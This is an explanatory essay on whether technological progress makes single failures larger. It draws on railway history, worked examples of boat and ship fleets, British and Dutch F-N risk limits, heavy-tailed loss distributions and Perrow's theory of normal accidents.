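# Does technological progress raise catastrophic risk by making single failures larger?

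## What is the claim that progress makes single failures larger?

An English stagecoach of the 1790s carried about a dozen people. The historian Barthold Niebuhr, who visited in 1798, counted six inside, four on the roof, a conductor and a coachman (reprinted in Pike's *Railway Adventures and Anecdotes*, 1888). If the coach lost a wheel, the accident could hurt few people beyond those twelve. On 8 May 1842 an axle broke on the front locomotive of a packed train carrying hundreds of people from Versailles to Paris. The fault was about as ordinary as a lost wheel, but the engine dropped to the ground and stopped, the second engine ran up over it, and more than fifty people died in the wreck and the fire.

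The winding spring argument generalises from cases like this one. According to the argument, each gain in capability or efficiency, such as a larger ship, a denser transport network or a more concentrated food plant, puts more at stake in a single failure, so disasters become rarer but worse. On this view, progress stores up harm the way a wound spring stores energy, which comes out all at once if the catch slips. It is unclear who first used the image, but it is close to literal for steam. Kuenker (2016), in *In the Unlikely Event*, a history of American steamboat and railway disasters, points out that the power that drove boats up rivers could also blow them apart, and that higher speeds made every collision and derailment more violent.

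Laid out step by step, the argument has four premises:

1. Gains in capability or efficiency often come from putting more people, goods or functions into one unit or one network.
2. The harm that a failure does grows with what the unit or network contains.
3. Nobody can eliminate failures altogether.
4. As units and networks grow, failures do not become rare enough to make up for their greater size.

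The conclusion is that aggregate catastrophic risk, roughly the chance of an enormous loss from any cause, rises as technology improves. Most of the dispute is about premise 4, which concerns whether safety improves faster than scale. Hardly anyone denies that things break, or that more people can drown when a big ship sinks than when a small one does.

### The terms

A single failure is an accident, fault or outbreak with one origin, together with everything it sets off. The broken axle, the pile-up and the fire at Versailles count as one failure, and so does an epidemic that starts from one infected traveller.

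Frequency is how often failures of a given kind happen, per year or per unit of use, such as a mile travelled. Severity is how much harm one failure does, in deaths, money or people affected. Exposure means the people and assets that one failure could harm. Everyone on the Versailles train was exposed, though most of them survived. Yearly frequency multiplied by average severity gives the expected loss, which is the average harm per year. Aggregate catastrophic risk is the chance, across all causes, of losses above a stated, very high threshold in a given period.

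Catastrophic risk can rise while expected loss stays the same. Suppose a thousand people make a journey every day, and every vehicle has a 1 in 100,000 chance per trip of a crash that kills everyone aboard. If they travel in a hundred coaches of ten, a coach crashes about every three years and ten people die. If they travel in ten trains of a hundred, a train crashes about every 27 years and a hundred people die. The expected loss is a little under four deaths a year either way, but only a train crash can kill fifty people at once.

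So "make up for" in premise 4 could refer to expected loss or to the chance of a very large loss, and the two are easy to confuse. Rarer failures may keep expected loss steady, or greatly reduce it, while the chance of a very large loss rises.

### How well the premises stand up

Premise 1 includes the word "often" because some gains in capability split people up. Horn (2011), in *Die Zukunft der Dinge* ("The Future of Things"), an essay on how novels and films picture accidents, observes that the car crash befalls individuals, because two objects collide and only one of them need have a person in it. A society that moves from trains to cars gains much mobility and makes its typical single failure smaller, whatever happens to the total number of deaths. Kuenker describes the opposite move. Americans who had travelled on foot, on horseback or with a few others in a coach became passengers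 among many on steamboats and trains, whose pace and route somebody else had set. Travelling together, and at greater speed, exposed many of them to a single mistake.

A Victorian railway accident illustrates premise 3. In June 1865 a train carrying Charles Dickens came to a viaduct at Staplehurst, in Kent, where two sections of rail were missing. According to Weber State University's *The Modern Accident*, a collection of sources on early crashes, the rules for this situation required a labourer to set detonators (small charges that bang under the wheels) along a thousand yards of track and stand at the far end with a red flag. The foreman had put him only 554 yards out, with two detonators to use in case of fog. The afternoon was sunny, so he did not use them. The driver saw the flag but could not stop in time. A better rule would have done little good, because the crew was not following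 the existing one.

Jones-Imhotep writes in *The Dangers of Systems* that people thought of accidents as freak occurrences before the railways, but by the 1860s they believed that flawed people and imperfect materials routinely produced accidents in large railway systems. The sociologist Charles Perrow later built a theory of accidents on a related idea. Still, "routinely" describes how often accidents happen, and a failure that nobody can rule out may become extremely rare.

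Premise 4 is about how rare the failures are, and the evidence from early railways doesn't clearly favor either side. One calculation of the period put the odds of a British passenger surviving a given journey at more than eight million to one, and found the train probably safer than a horse or a carriage. Trains may well have been the safest way to travel in Britain, even though their crashes were horrifying. American steam travel was more dangerous. Kuenker cites an estimate that as many as 7,000 steamboat passengers died between 1807 and 1852, but also cites statistical work that puts deaths per mile on both steamboats and trains at about the level of twentieth-century cars.

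The historical article *Risks and the perception of risks in a changing society* examines the same question for a whole country, asking whether people have lived with more or less risk since the middle of the nineteenth century. It proposes measuring this by the yearly total of fatal accidents, relative to all deaths and the size of the population. This measure is sensible for tracking expected loss but poor for tracking catastrophic risk, because a disaster that happens on average once in two hundred years will be missing from most hundred-year records, and the totals will look excellent until it happens.

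The four premises also don't entail the conclusion. They concern only failures of systems that people build and run, while aggregate catastrophic risk covers every cause, including old ones that technology has reduced or eliminated. Smallpox, for example, once killed on an enormous scale and now exists only in laboratories. All four premises could be true of railways, power grids and food plants while overall risk fell, because progress had removed something worse. The conclusion therefore requires a broader version of premise 4, in which all the protection that progress brings, against old dangers as well as new ones, fails to keep up with the growth in what one failure can destroy.

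### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician John von Neumann made an early, related argument in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955). He thought that a crisis was maturing because the environment in which technology had to develop had become "both undersized and underorganized". The planet was staying the same size while the effects of human actions, above all explosions, could reach further across it. Much of his concern was with deliberate destruction, so his argument resembles the winding spring argument but is not the same.

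The cultural historian Wolfgang Schivelbusch came closer in "The Accident", a short chapter of *The Railway Journey* (1977). He contrasted a coach's broken axle, which held up a slow and bumpy trip, with the broken axle at Versailles, which caused a panic across Europe. He concluded that accidents become more severe in strict proportion to how advanced the technology is.

Part of the reason is what he called the "machine ensemble". The sociologist Javier Caletrío (2013) explains in *The Railway Journey*, a review with the same title as the book, that rails and vehicles form one indivisible machine, so a railway cannot take the loose, individual traffic that a road can. Caletrío admires the book but finds some of its reflections poorly grounded in evidence. The strict proportion seems to have the same weakness. It is a historian's generalisation from striking cases, and the car is an obvious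 exception.

Paul Virilio, a French philosopher of speed, is the writer people most often quote on this subject. In *The Museum of Accidents* (1986) he wrote, "To innovate the vessel was already to innovate the shipwreck." He also paired the locomotive with the derailment, the aeroplane with the air crash and electricity with electrocution. His point is that each invention brings its own kind of accident. It does not follow that accidents get larger, since even a canoe can capsize.

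Virilio's claim about size comes from a different part of his work. *Inventing the Shipwreck*, an essay by the historian Zachary Loeb in the online magazine Real Life, traces how Virilio came to see a drift from "local" accidents, such as car crashes, towards "general" ones that affect the entire world at once. He also wrote of "global", "total" and "integral" accidents; an integral accident includes a whole string of other failures. He attributed the drift to speed. In an interview that Featherstone quotes in *Speed and Violence*, Virilio argued that communications had reached the physical limit, the speed of electromagnetic waves, and that an accident in such a network would have no particular location and could reach most of its users.

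Virilio's claim is suggestive, and it describes computer networks better than most writing from the 1990s does. It fits his favourite examples less well. He returned repeatedly to the 1986 explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which killed seven people. Hundreds of millions saw it on television, and Virilio tended to confuse the size of an accident's audience with the size of its harm.

In the same interview he also made a point for the other side, insisting that technologies develop by analysing and overcoming their accidents. Railway collisions led engineers to adopt the block system, which keeps two trains off the same stretch of track, and the sinking of the Titanic, he said, led to SOS. (In fact the Titanic's own radio operators sent SOS, and rules about keeping radio watch round the clock followed the sinking.) If engineers learn from every accident, accidents become less frequent,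 which counts against premise 4. But this kind of learning requires accidents small enough for people to recover and apply the lesson.

The best popular statement of the general thesis is Colin Dickey's essay *A fault in our design*, in the online magazine Aeon. Dickey grants most of the case for progress, noting that life expectancy has nearly doubled since 1850 and that cars, planes and bridges keep getting safer. But he argues that the same technologies can turn a harmless thing into a dangerous one. He calls this a "reverse sublime", reversing Kant's idea that a terrifying force of nature becomes sublime once people can watch it from safety.

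Dickey's clearest example is the solar storm of September 1859, which lit up the sky as far south as Honolulu and caused minor trouble on telegraph wires. A storm of the same strength today could do far more damage because we now depend on electricity grids, and it could burn out the large transformers they need. Dickey cites a 2008 estimate by the US National Research Council that the country might need four to ten years, and trillions of dollars, to recover.

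Some of Dickey's other examples belong to a different argument. Falling vaccination rates and drug-resistant bacteria are cases of people forgetting a danger or misusing a remedy, and even the fast ship that brought smallpox to Hawaii in 1853 was small. The forgetting does bear on premise 4, however. Dickey quotes the engineer Henry Petroski, who held that designers forget the lessons of past failures during long runs of success. If he is right, a fall in the frequency of failures may partly reverse itself.

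### Two claims that are easy to confuse with it

The winding spring argument concerns useful things that go wrong, such as ferries, power grids and food plants, and it would be just as strong if no one had ever built a weapon. Inventions that are dangerous in themselves are a separate concern. A bomb does its harm when it works, and Virilio himself set weapons apart as objects whose makers try to increase the destruction they cause. The philosopher Nick Bostrom fears that some future invention might by default destroy any civilisation that makes it, and that danger would also lie in the invention itself.

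The "progress trap" is the idea that a society can ruin itself by solving one problem after another in ways that use up the resources it depends on. Ronald Wright, who popularized the phrase in *A Short History of Progress* (2004), gave the example that Stone Age hunters who learned to kill two mammoths instead of one had made progress, but those who learned to drive a whole herd over a cliff had made too much. The encyclopedia article *Progress trap* gives fossil fuels and climate change as an example, and reports the view of another writer, O'Leary, that such traps come from a habit of narrow, technical problem-solving.

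Writers on technology often put all of these together. *Tragedies of Technology* (Grossarth and Grunwald, 2026) collects cases in which a technology's promise turned into its opposite, including climate change and the locked cockpit door. Regulators required that door after the attacks of September 2001 to keep hijackers out. In 2015 it let a suicidal Germanwings co-pilot shut out his captain and fly everyone aboard into a mountain. The reversal was terrible, but the lock did not increase the possible size of the failure, because the aircraft held no more people with it than without it.

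The harm from climate change builds up gradually from millions of engines and furnaces, nearly all working as intended, rather than from a single failure. It therefore needs different remedies. Replacing one large coal-fired power station with ten small ones limits the damage a single breakdown can do, but the coal still burns at the same rate.

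## When is one large failure worse than many small ones?

Moving the same travellers from coaches to trains can leave the expected loss unchanged while making larger disasters possible. Two imaginary fleets illustrate how this affects the variation in yearly losses. One has a thousand boats carrying 10 people each, and the other has ten ships carrying 1,000 each. Both fleets start each year full, and each vessel independently has a 1% chance per year of sinking with everyone aboard.

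Both fleets carry 10,000 people and lose an average of 100 a year, so a passenger is equally safe in either. But the boats lose between 40 and 160 people in nearly every year, while the ships usually lose nobody and occasionally lose a thousand. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year falls from the average, is about 31 deaths for the boats and 315 for the ships. The ships have a 9.6% chance each year of losing at least 1,000 people. The boats could lose that many only if at least 100 of them sank in the same year, and the chance of that is less than 1 in 10^60.

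If N vessels carry n people each and each vessel sinks independently with probability p, the average loss is Npn and the standard deviation is n√(Np(1 − p)). If the same total number of people travel in vessels a hundred times larger, and p doesn't change, the average loss stays the same but the standard deviation becomes ten times larger.

The ships have a 37% chance of going ten years without a death, so a short record can make them look safe, as it can with any rare disaster.

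All of this assumes that the boats sink independently. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2019), in *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications*, imagine a hundred ladders, each with a one-in-ten chance of falling. If the ladders stand apart, they will essentially never all fall together. Tying them together makes each one less likely to fall, but they could now all fall at once. Weather or a shared defect can link boats in a similar way. If the only danger to the thousand boats is a storm that comes once a century and sinks them all, the average is still 100 deaths a year, but the deaths come 10,000 at a time. So the number of separate failures matters, and having many boats is no protection if one cause can sink them all.

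### How much safer must a larger vessel be?

The expected loss per vessel is p × n, so the break-even rule is that p must fall k-fold when n grows k-fold. For example, a ship that carries a hundred times as many people as a boat must be a hundred times less likely to sink, or more people will die per year on the average ship than on the average boat.

Whether a whole fleet has to meet this rule depends on how many people travel. If the same 10,000 people travel, each ship replaces a hundred boats. Average deaths then stay at 100 a year even if ships are no safer than boats, because the smaller number of vessels exactly offsets the larger loss when one sinks. If a thousand ships replace the thousand boats, a million people travel, and each ship must be a hundred times safer to keep average deaths from rising. With no improvement in safety, average deaths rise a hundredfold, although each passenger's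 own risk is still 1%, as in the first case.

The required improvement in safety is greater if a disaster's weight grows faster than its death toll. Suppose a planner scores each disaster by the square of its death toll, so that a lost boat scores 100 and a lost ship scores a million. With the same 10,000 passengers, the boats then score 1,000 a year on average and the ships 100,000, so the ships must become a hundred times safer to match the boats. More generally, if a disaster with n deaths scores nʷ and vessels become k times larger, the chance of sinking must fall by a factor of kʷ⁻¹ when total traffic is fixed, and by kʷ when the number of vessels is fixed.

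| Fleet | Chance that a given vessel sinks in a year | Average deaths a year | Standard deviation | Chance of 1,000 or more deaths in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 boats of 10 | 1% | 100 | 31 | practically zero |
| 10 ships of 1,000 | 1% | 100 | 315 | 9.6% |
| 10 safer ships of 1,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 32 | 0.1% |

Defenders of progress usually have the safer ships in mind. These ships are a hundred times larger than the boats and a hundred times safer, and they prevent 99 of every 100 deaths. The winding spring argument is still right in one respect, because a disaster that the boats would never have produced now happens about once in a thousand years.

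### Should every death count the same?

Most people would surely take the safer ships. But a planner who squares the death toll would be indifferent, since both fleets score 1,000 a year. That planner would accept an average of 99 extra drownings a year to avoid one great wreck per millennium, which seems very hard to defend to the passengers.

The ethical case for counting every death equally starts from the fact that someone who drowns with nine others loses as much as someone who drowns with 999, and their families lose as much too. If a safety budget could save ten people a year from small accidents or five from large ones, spending it on the large ones lets five more people die each year. Counting deaths equally leads to measuring risk by the expected number of deaths. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this sense of "risk" entered risk analysis with an influential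 American study of reactor safety in 1975 and is now standard in many technical fields.

There are still good reasons to give large failures extra weight, but most of them concern harm that a count of the first deaths leaves out. Limited rescue capacity is the clearest example. Suppose lifeboats can save five people per sinking before the cold kills the rest. The boats now lose 50 people a year on average, and the ships lose 99.5. A planner who counts every death equally will therefore treat the large failures as worse, provided the count includes people who die because rescue is limited. The Cabinet Office's *Accidental fire or explosion at an onshore major hazard (COMAH) site*, the British government's planning entry for a major chemical accident, lists hospital surge capacity, specialist treatment and search teams among the things such an accident would require. When those run out, people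 die of injuries they would have survived after a smaller accident.

A single large loss can also be harder to recover from than a series of small ones. A port that loses ten people at a time can train a new pilot or find a new doctor between sinkings, but if it loses a thousand in one night, there may be nobody left to do the training.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that one large shock nearly always does more harm than many small ones of the same total size. One big stone does more harm than pebbles of the same total weight, and a fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre. They reason that if small shocks added up to a break, fragile things would not survive as long as they do. A coffee cup survives countless tiny tremors, but one strong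 earthquake will smash it. The argument is persuasive up to the breaking point. Past that point, concentrating the force reduces the damage, because a force strong enough to break ten cups breaks only one if all of it lands there. One large failure is therefore worse than many small ones when it pushes something past a threshold that the small ones would not have reached.

### Ruin

A large failure can cross a threshold that cannot be reversed. For example, an insurer that can pay for at most 500 deaths a year goes bankrupt if there are more. It will practically never fail if it insures the boats, but if it insures the ships, it has a 9.6% chance of failing each year and a 63% chance of failing within ten years. The average claim is the same in both cases, and premiums that comfortably cover the average will not help, because a bankrupt insurer cannot collect next year's premiums.

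Gamblers and insurers use the word "ruin" for a loss that leaves them unable to continue. Taleb and colleagues describe ruin as an absorbing barrier, a state that cannot be left once entered. Their central point is that a risk of ruin that sounds acceptable once becomes much larger with repetition. Someone who takes a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin 10,000 times has a 63% chance of being ruined, which rises to 99.3% if they take it 50,000 times.

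Repeating a small risk of ruin makes ruin almost certain eventually, unless people keep reducing the risk fast enough. If each repetition carried half the risk of the one before, starting at 1 in 10,000, the total chance of ruin would never reach 1 in 5,000, no matter how many repetitions followed.

Taleb and colleagues also treat the harm of ruin as infinite, and conclude that no finite benefit can justify any real chance of it. Applied generally, this rule would give no way to choose between options, because almost any large decision, including the decision to do nothing, has some tiny chance of contributing to disaster. They avoid the problem by restricting the rule to harm that can spread without limit. In their view, it covers genetically modified crops but not nuclear power in small quantities, because nuclear accidents stay local. One can accept this distinction without agreeing about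 the crops, since other people can recover from an insurer's ruin, but nobody would be left to recover from the ruin of humanity.

### Official limits on large accidents

Regulators usually quantify these considerations with a frequency-number (F-N) curve. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people. Both scales usually go up in powers of ten. The curve for the boats is flat at ten accidents a year up to N = 10, then drops to zero. The curve for the ships is flat at one accident every ten years up to N = 1,000.

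The ends of both curves lie on one straight line with a slope of −1, along which F falls tenfold whenever N rises tenfold. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that every point on such a line has the same product of frequency and deaths. For the two fleets, the product is 100. A regulator can use a line like this as a limit and ask that a plant's curve stay below it. *Safety Standards*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, gives a general formula for these limits, in which F may not exceed C/Nᵅ. C sets the height of the line and α its steepness. A line with α = 1 counts as risk-neutral, and a line with α = 2 as averse to large accidents.

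Britain's one official limit comes from *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the decision-making guide of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). It proposes that an accident killing 50 or more people at a single major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The limit came more from politics than from theory. It goes back to studies of the refineries and gas stores at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, was written for inspectors of chemical sites and extended the limit to other death tolls using a line with a slope of −1.

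The Dutch line is much steeper. Provincie Zuid-Holland's *Handreiking externe veiligheid ter verduidelijking en als handvat bij artikel 7.18* (2024), a guide for planning officials, explains that an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times less likely. The rule's stated purpose is to prevent the disruption of society, which is an argument about recovery more than about the value of each life.

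| Deaths in one accident | British limit, extended at slope −1 (per year) | Dutch line for a fixed site (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a billion |

The Dutch line is a hundred times stricter than the British one at ten deaths and ten thousand times stricter at a thousand, but these ratios don't show how much safer Dutch plants are. *Tolerable or Acceptable* (2005), a comparison of the two systems, warns that even numerically identical criteria need not mean the same thing in both countries. Dutch officials must consider the line as a reference value, but they may approve a project that exceeds it. HSE's withdrawn guidance told inspectors not to enforce improvements where the only concern was the number of people who might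 die together.

The British line is also less neutral than its slope suggests, because it applies to each site separately. A hundred sites that each just meet the limit at ten deaths would together kill an average of one person a year, while one site that just meets it at a thousand deaths would kill an average of one person per century. An industry that merged its hundred plants into one would therefore have to cut its average annual deaths a hundredfold, as the break-even rule requires.

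Dutch flood engineers proposed another kind of limit, which applies to a whole country. As TU Delft describes it, average yearly deaths plus three standard deviations should stay below 100 times a factor for how voluntary the activity is. This sum is about 194 for the boats and about 1,044 for the ships. For something as voluntary as motorcycling, the limit would be 1,000, which puts the boats well below it and the ships slightly above.

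### What is wrong with the lines

In the best-known criticism of F-N limits, *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argue that the limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions.

Such a limit gives unreasonable results because it judges a whole curve by the one point that comes closest to the line or exceeds it by the most. For example, the limit might be F = 1/N, where F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people. A plant whose only possible accident kills 100 people, with a yearly chance of 1.1%, breaks this limit, though it kills an average of only 1.1 people a year. Another plant, which can have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths and whose curve is 5% below the line throughout, meets the limit but kills about seven people a year on average.

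*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives a worked example of the inconsistency, again with a limit of 1/N. One system kills 10 people once in ten years, and another kills 100 people once in a hundred years. Each is exactly at the limit. If they are treated as a single system with a combined limit of 2/N, accidents with ten or more deaths happen 0.11 times a year, against an allowed 0.2. The combined system is therefore at only 55% of its limit, although neither of its parts has changed.

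This is also a practical problem. *Groepsrisico beschouwen voor de afweging van maatregelen bij transportroutes* (den Breejen, 2025), an article by a Dutch safety consultant, describes how towns use the group-risk level (the F-N result) to decide which new buildings near a railway need fire or blast protection. The calculation covers a kilometre of track on either side of the plan, about 52 hectares, while a typical small project takes up one or two. Whether a new house needs expensive walls can therefore depend on an existing building 500 metres down the line. *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid*, from the Dutch institute for public safety (NIPV), explains that the new planning law replaces the group-risk test with mapped zones for fire, explosion and toxic cloud, but den Breejen finds that many towns still rely on the old number.

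Evans and Verlander would instead minimise average harm. The average harm from two plants together is the sum of the averages for each, so it makes no difference whether someone assesses them separately or together. A regulator could still build in aversion to large accidents by giving a thousand-death accident more than a thousand times the weight of a single death before taking the average, but would have to say how much more, and why.

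HSE has supported both sides on whether large accidents should get extra weight. The withdrawn guidance noted that research had questioned the extra weight, and it preferred to use expected deaths. But HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes legal guidance that judgments should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go". On balance, Evans and Verlander seem right about the lines, and their remedy works well for chemical plants, but it requires an average to minimise.

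### When there is no average

In the imaginary fleets, a sinking always kills either 10 people or 1,000. Epidemics and blackouts vary far more in size, and for some distributions of sizes the average does not exist.

Nobody weighs as much as ten average adults, so adding one person to a large group barely changes its average weight. Wealth varies far more, and Taleb and colleagues note that one person can be richer than the poorest two billion together. Quantities that vary like wealth have a heavy tail, and the standard model for them is a power law. If the smallest disaster has size 1, the chance that a disaster exceeds size x is 1/xᵅ, where α is called the tail exponent. A smaller α means a heavier tail. One disaster in 10,000 is more than a hundred times the size of the smallest when α = 2, compared with one in ten when α = 0.5.

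The average death toll of a disaster is the chance of a first death, plus the chance of a second, and so on. The range from 100 to 1,000 deaths has ten times as many of these chances to add up as the range from 10 to 100, but each is 10ᵅ times smaller. Each tenfold range therefore adds about 10¹⁻ᵅ times as much to the average as the range before it.

If α is 2, each band adds a tenth of the previous one and the total settles down. If α is 1, every band adds the same amount and the total grows forever. If α is 0.5, each band adds about three times more than the last. Calculus gives the same result: the average is α/(α − 1) when α is above 1, and infinite when α is 1 or less. (For the same reason, a plant whose F-N curve followed the British slope without end would have infinite expected deaths, so a limit of that kind also needs a cap on size.)

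Any list of past disasters has an average, but when α is below 1, that average never settles as the list grows. With α = 0.5, the largest of a hundred disasters is typically about 20,000 times the smallest possible one, and the largest of a thousand is about two million times. Ten times as much data gives an average roughly ten times as high. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam point out that even with α somewhat above 1, the presence or absence of a single event can badly distort the estimate. When α is below 2, the true standard deviation is infinite, so the measure that distinguished the boats from the ships no longer works.

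No disaster can kill more people than there are, so the true average is always finite, but it depends mostly on the cap. Take α = 0.5 again, which is in the range researchers have suggested for losses at nuclear plants. If no disaster can exceed 10,000 times the smallest, the average is about 200 times the smallest. If the cap rises to a million, the average rises to about 2,000, even though 99 in 100 disasters are unchanged. A technology that only raised the cap could therefore multiply the expected loss tenfold, and no one could see the increase in a record of ordinary accidents, however long.

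## How does efficiency make failures larger?

Engineers want more output from the same steel, staff or fuel, and pursuing it raises the limit on how bad a disaster can be, usually as a side effect. This happens in at least four ways: units get larger, parts become more tightly coupled, slack disappears, or many users come to depend on one component. Systems often combine several of these, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

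### Larger units

Doubling a storage tank's height and diameter takes four times as much steel but gives eight times the volume, if its walls can stay the same thickness. Each litre of storage then needs half as much steel, but a single leak or spark can reach eight times as much stored material.

Nineteenth-century gunpowder makers kept their sheds apart to limit the damage from explosions. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, revised 1999) describes DuPont's powder works on the Brandywine river in Delaware, where the walls facing the river were flimsy, so the frequent explosions blew out over the water and spared the neighbouring sheds. Later industries often concentrated production instead. Perrow's encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) gives the example of American nuclear plants, which took their design from the navy. The navy's reactors were small and did not have to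 run continuously at high output. Power companies enlarged the design for economies of scale, in Perrow's view to an unsafe level.

The harm a large unit does depends on much besides its size. In 1984 a leak from Union Carbide's chemical plant at Bhopal, in India, killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. The US government later counted 17 releases in 20 years at American plants that had the same potential for harm. None caused a comparable disaster, because that also requires wind that carries the chemicals toward people who live nearby and have not been warned. So a larger unit raises the worst-case harm much more reliably than the typical harm.

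The break-even rule requires a larger unit to fail less often than a small one, but *Big Is Fragile* (Ansar, Flyvbjerg and colleagues, 2017) argues that large investments break more easily. It borrows a comparison from Taleb, in which killing a cat might take a stone twice the cat's weight, while a boulder half an elephant's weight could kill the elephant. The paper attributes this fragility to the number of possible interactions growing faster than the number of parts, which gives a small error more ways to spread. A big project is also hard to reverse or repurpose once it goes wrong.

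The evidence comes from 245 large dams in 65 countries, built between 1934 and 2007. Three-quarters cost more than planned. The median overrun was 27%, but the average was 96% because a few dams went far over budget. Colombia's Guavio dam cost six times its estimate, and its planners had tested their calculations only against an overrun of 15%. Planners typically expected a dam's benefits to be 1.4 times its costs, so an overrun of 40% cancelled the expected net benefit. Overruns were at least that large for 47% of the dams, compared with 14% of roads and 25% of bridges and tunnels. The share for railways was slightly higher than for dams.

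This is good evidence that big dams are risky investments, but it is little evidence about physical disasters, since a dam that "broke" in this sense may stand safely for a century. The sample also contains no small dams, so the comparison with roads can't separate the effect of a project's size from that of its type. Overruns averaged only 11% in North America and 104% elsewhere, which suggests that who builds a dam and where also matter a great deal. Ansar and colleagues had no full record of the benefits, so they assumed that these arrived as planned. That assumption probably makes the dams look better than they were, since the 84 hydroelectric projects for which they had data fell short of their planned benefits by an average of at least 11%.

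### Tighter coupling

A chemical plant can save fuel by using waste heat from one stage of production to warm an earlier stage, but a fault in the later stage then changes the temperature in the earlier one. Similarly, removing the storage tanks between stages keeps material from sitting idle, but a stoppage in any stage then quickly halts all the others.

According to Perrow, a tightly coupled system has processes that cannot wait, steps that must follow a fixed order, and only one way to reach the result. When something goes wrong in such a system, people depend mostly on safety devices that someone thought to install beforehand, whereas in a loosely coupled system they can often improvise with whatever is at hand.

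A connection can spread harm to a neighbour, but the neighbour can also absorb it. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) studies this trade-off with a "sandpile" model. Grains of sand, which represent load, fall at random onto the nodes of a network. A node that reaches its capacity topples and passes one grain to each neighbour, which may then topple too. Most of these cascades are small, but a few run through nearly the whole network.

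In simulations of two networks with 2,000 nodes each, the chance of a cascade that toppled more than half of a given network fell by about 70% as the share of nodes linked to the other network rose from 0.1% to about 7.5%. With more links than that, the chance rose again. A few links let the other network absorb the overflow, which usually died out there. With many links, the overflow came back more easily, and the other network's own large cascades spread across more often.

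The best number of links for one network was not the best for the pair. As the researchers added links, the largest cascades across both networks kept growing. The growth was fairly small and came mainly from the extra capacity that each new link added and the load that filled it. When they redirected existing links instead of adding new ones, the largest cascades hardly grew. In this model, the size of the worst failure depended more on how much load the system stored than on how its parts were connected.

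Neighbouring networks may also do best with different numbers of links between them. When one network had more capacity than the other, the lower-capacity network did best with about 5% of its nodes linked and the higher-capacity one with about 30%.

Brummitt and colleagues also ran the model on the layouts of two real power grids in the southeastern United States, connected by eight lines. Here too, doubling the number of connecting lines reduced the largest cascades in one of the grids. But the model leaves out the physical laws that govern how current flows, so it isn't a sound basis for deciding how many lines a real grid needs.

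### Loss of slack

Suppose ten power lines share a load equally, and each can carry 100 units. If each carries 80, any two can fail and the other eight can still carry the full 800 units. Raising the load to 95 per line delivers 19% more power through the same equipment. But if one line then fails, the other nine must carry nearly 106 units each, so they overload and the whole supply stops.

In this example, losing slack makes blackouts more frequent as well as larger, because a blackout used to require three lines to be out at once and now requires only one. Cutting slack alone therefore doesn't produce rarer but worse disasters. That pattern appears only if something else, such as the reliability of each line, improves enough to compensate.

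Slack is tempting to cut because it costs money every day and is useful only occasionally. It can also be hard to recognise, because a nearby competitor can provide it. Perrow (2012), in *Getting to Catastrophe*, contrasts two American textile industries of similar size in the nineteenth century. New England's giant mills made cheap cloth very profitably, but were vulnerable to downturns, fires and floods. Around Philadelphia, the industry consisted of small family firms, and when one ran out of orders, its workers moved to another nearby. Both industries began a slow decline at the end of the century, as foreign competition grew and mills in the American South paid lower wages. Having other employers nearby helped when one firm failed, but did little against a danger that hit all the firms at once.

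Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam trace the problem to coordination. A factory that puts all its workers on one assembly line can make huge numbers of one product, but those workers can no longer make many different things. A very efficient system, they argue, adapts poorly to shocks that its designers did not foresee. Soviet planners tried to avoid the waste of several businesses doing the same job, and they ended up with an economy that could not adapt. But the trade-off between efficiency and adaptability is strict only for a fixed set of people and machines. A factory that buys better machines may become both more efficient and more flexible, so progress doesn't have to reduce spare capacity.

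### Shared components

Two firms that have no dealings with each other can still fail on the same day if they rely on the same supplier. The computer scientist Russ Abbott, in *Emergence Explained* (2006), uses payroll as his example. Many organisations now hand payroll to a specialist company, which benefits from economies of scale and can concentrate its expertise. He thinks failures may become "less frequent" but "more global", because the specialist is more reliable than the average in-house payroll department but does much more damage when it fails.

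Suppose a thousand firms each run their own payroll and each misses one payday every ten years. That makes 100 missed paydays a year, or about two a week. If all the firms move to one service that fails once a century, each firm's payroll becomes ten times more reliable, and the average falls to ten missed paydays a year. But when the service fails, the employees of all thousand firms go unpaid at once. Banks and landlords can easily accept late payments from the staff of two firms, but they may not be able to accept them from the staff of a thousand.

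Abbott suggests that outsourcing changes the distribution of failures from a bell curve to a power law. A market with a few giant providers and many small ones might produce a power law, but one provider with a fixed number of clients would not, because all its failures would be the same size. Abbott offers no failure records. He also mentions that companies have begun to sell disaster planning as a service, which could help.

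Shared components also weaken backups. Suppose a safety pump fails one time in 1,000 when a plant needs it. Two independent pumps will both fail only one time in a million. But if both run on an electrical supply that fails one time in 10,000, the plant will lose both pumps about a hundred times as often. Adding a third pump on the same supply would barely reduce that risk. A pump of a different make with its own supply would help much more, but the plant would lose some of the savings from buying and maintaining only one kind.

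Perrow cites E. W. Hagen, an editor of the journal Nuclear Safety, who blamed common-mode failures on the growing complexity of designs. Engineers had often added that complexity to prevent common-mode failures, and they usually responded to the remaining failures by adding even more components.

### Normal accidents

Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, developed his theory after being asked for a paper on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. He concluded that some systems will eventually have a serious accident however hard people try to prevent it. These systems combine tight coupling with what he called interactive complexity, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see.

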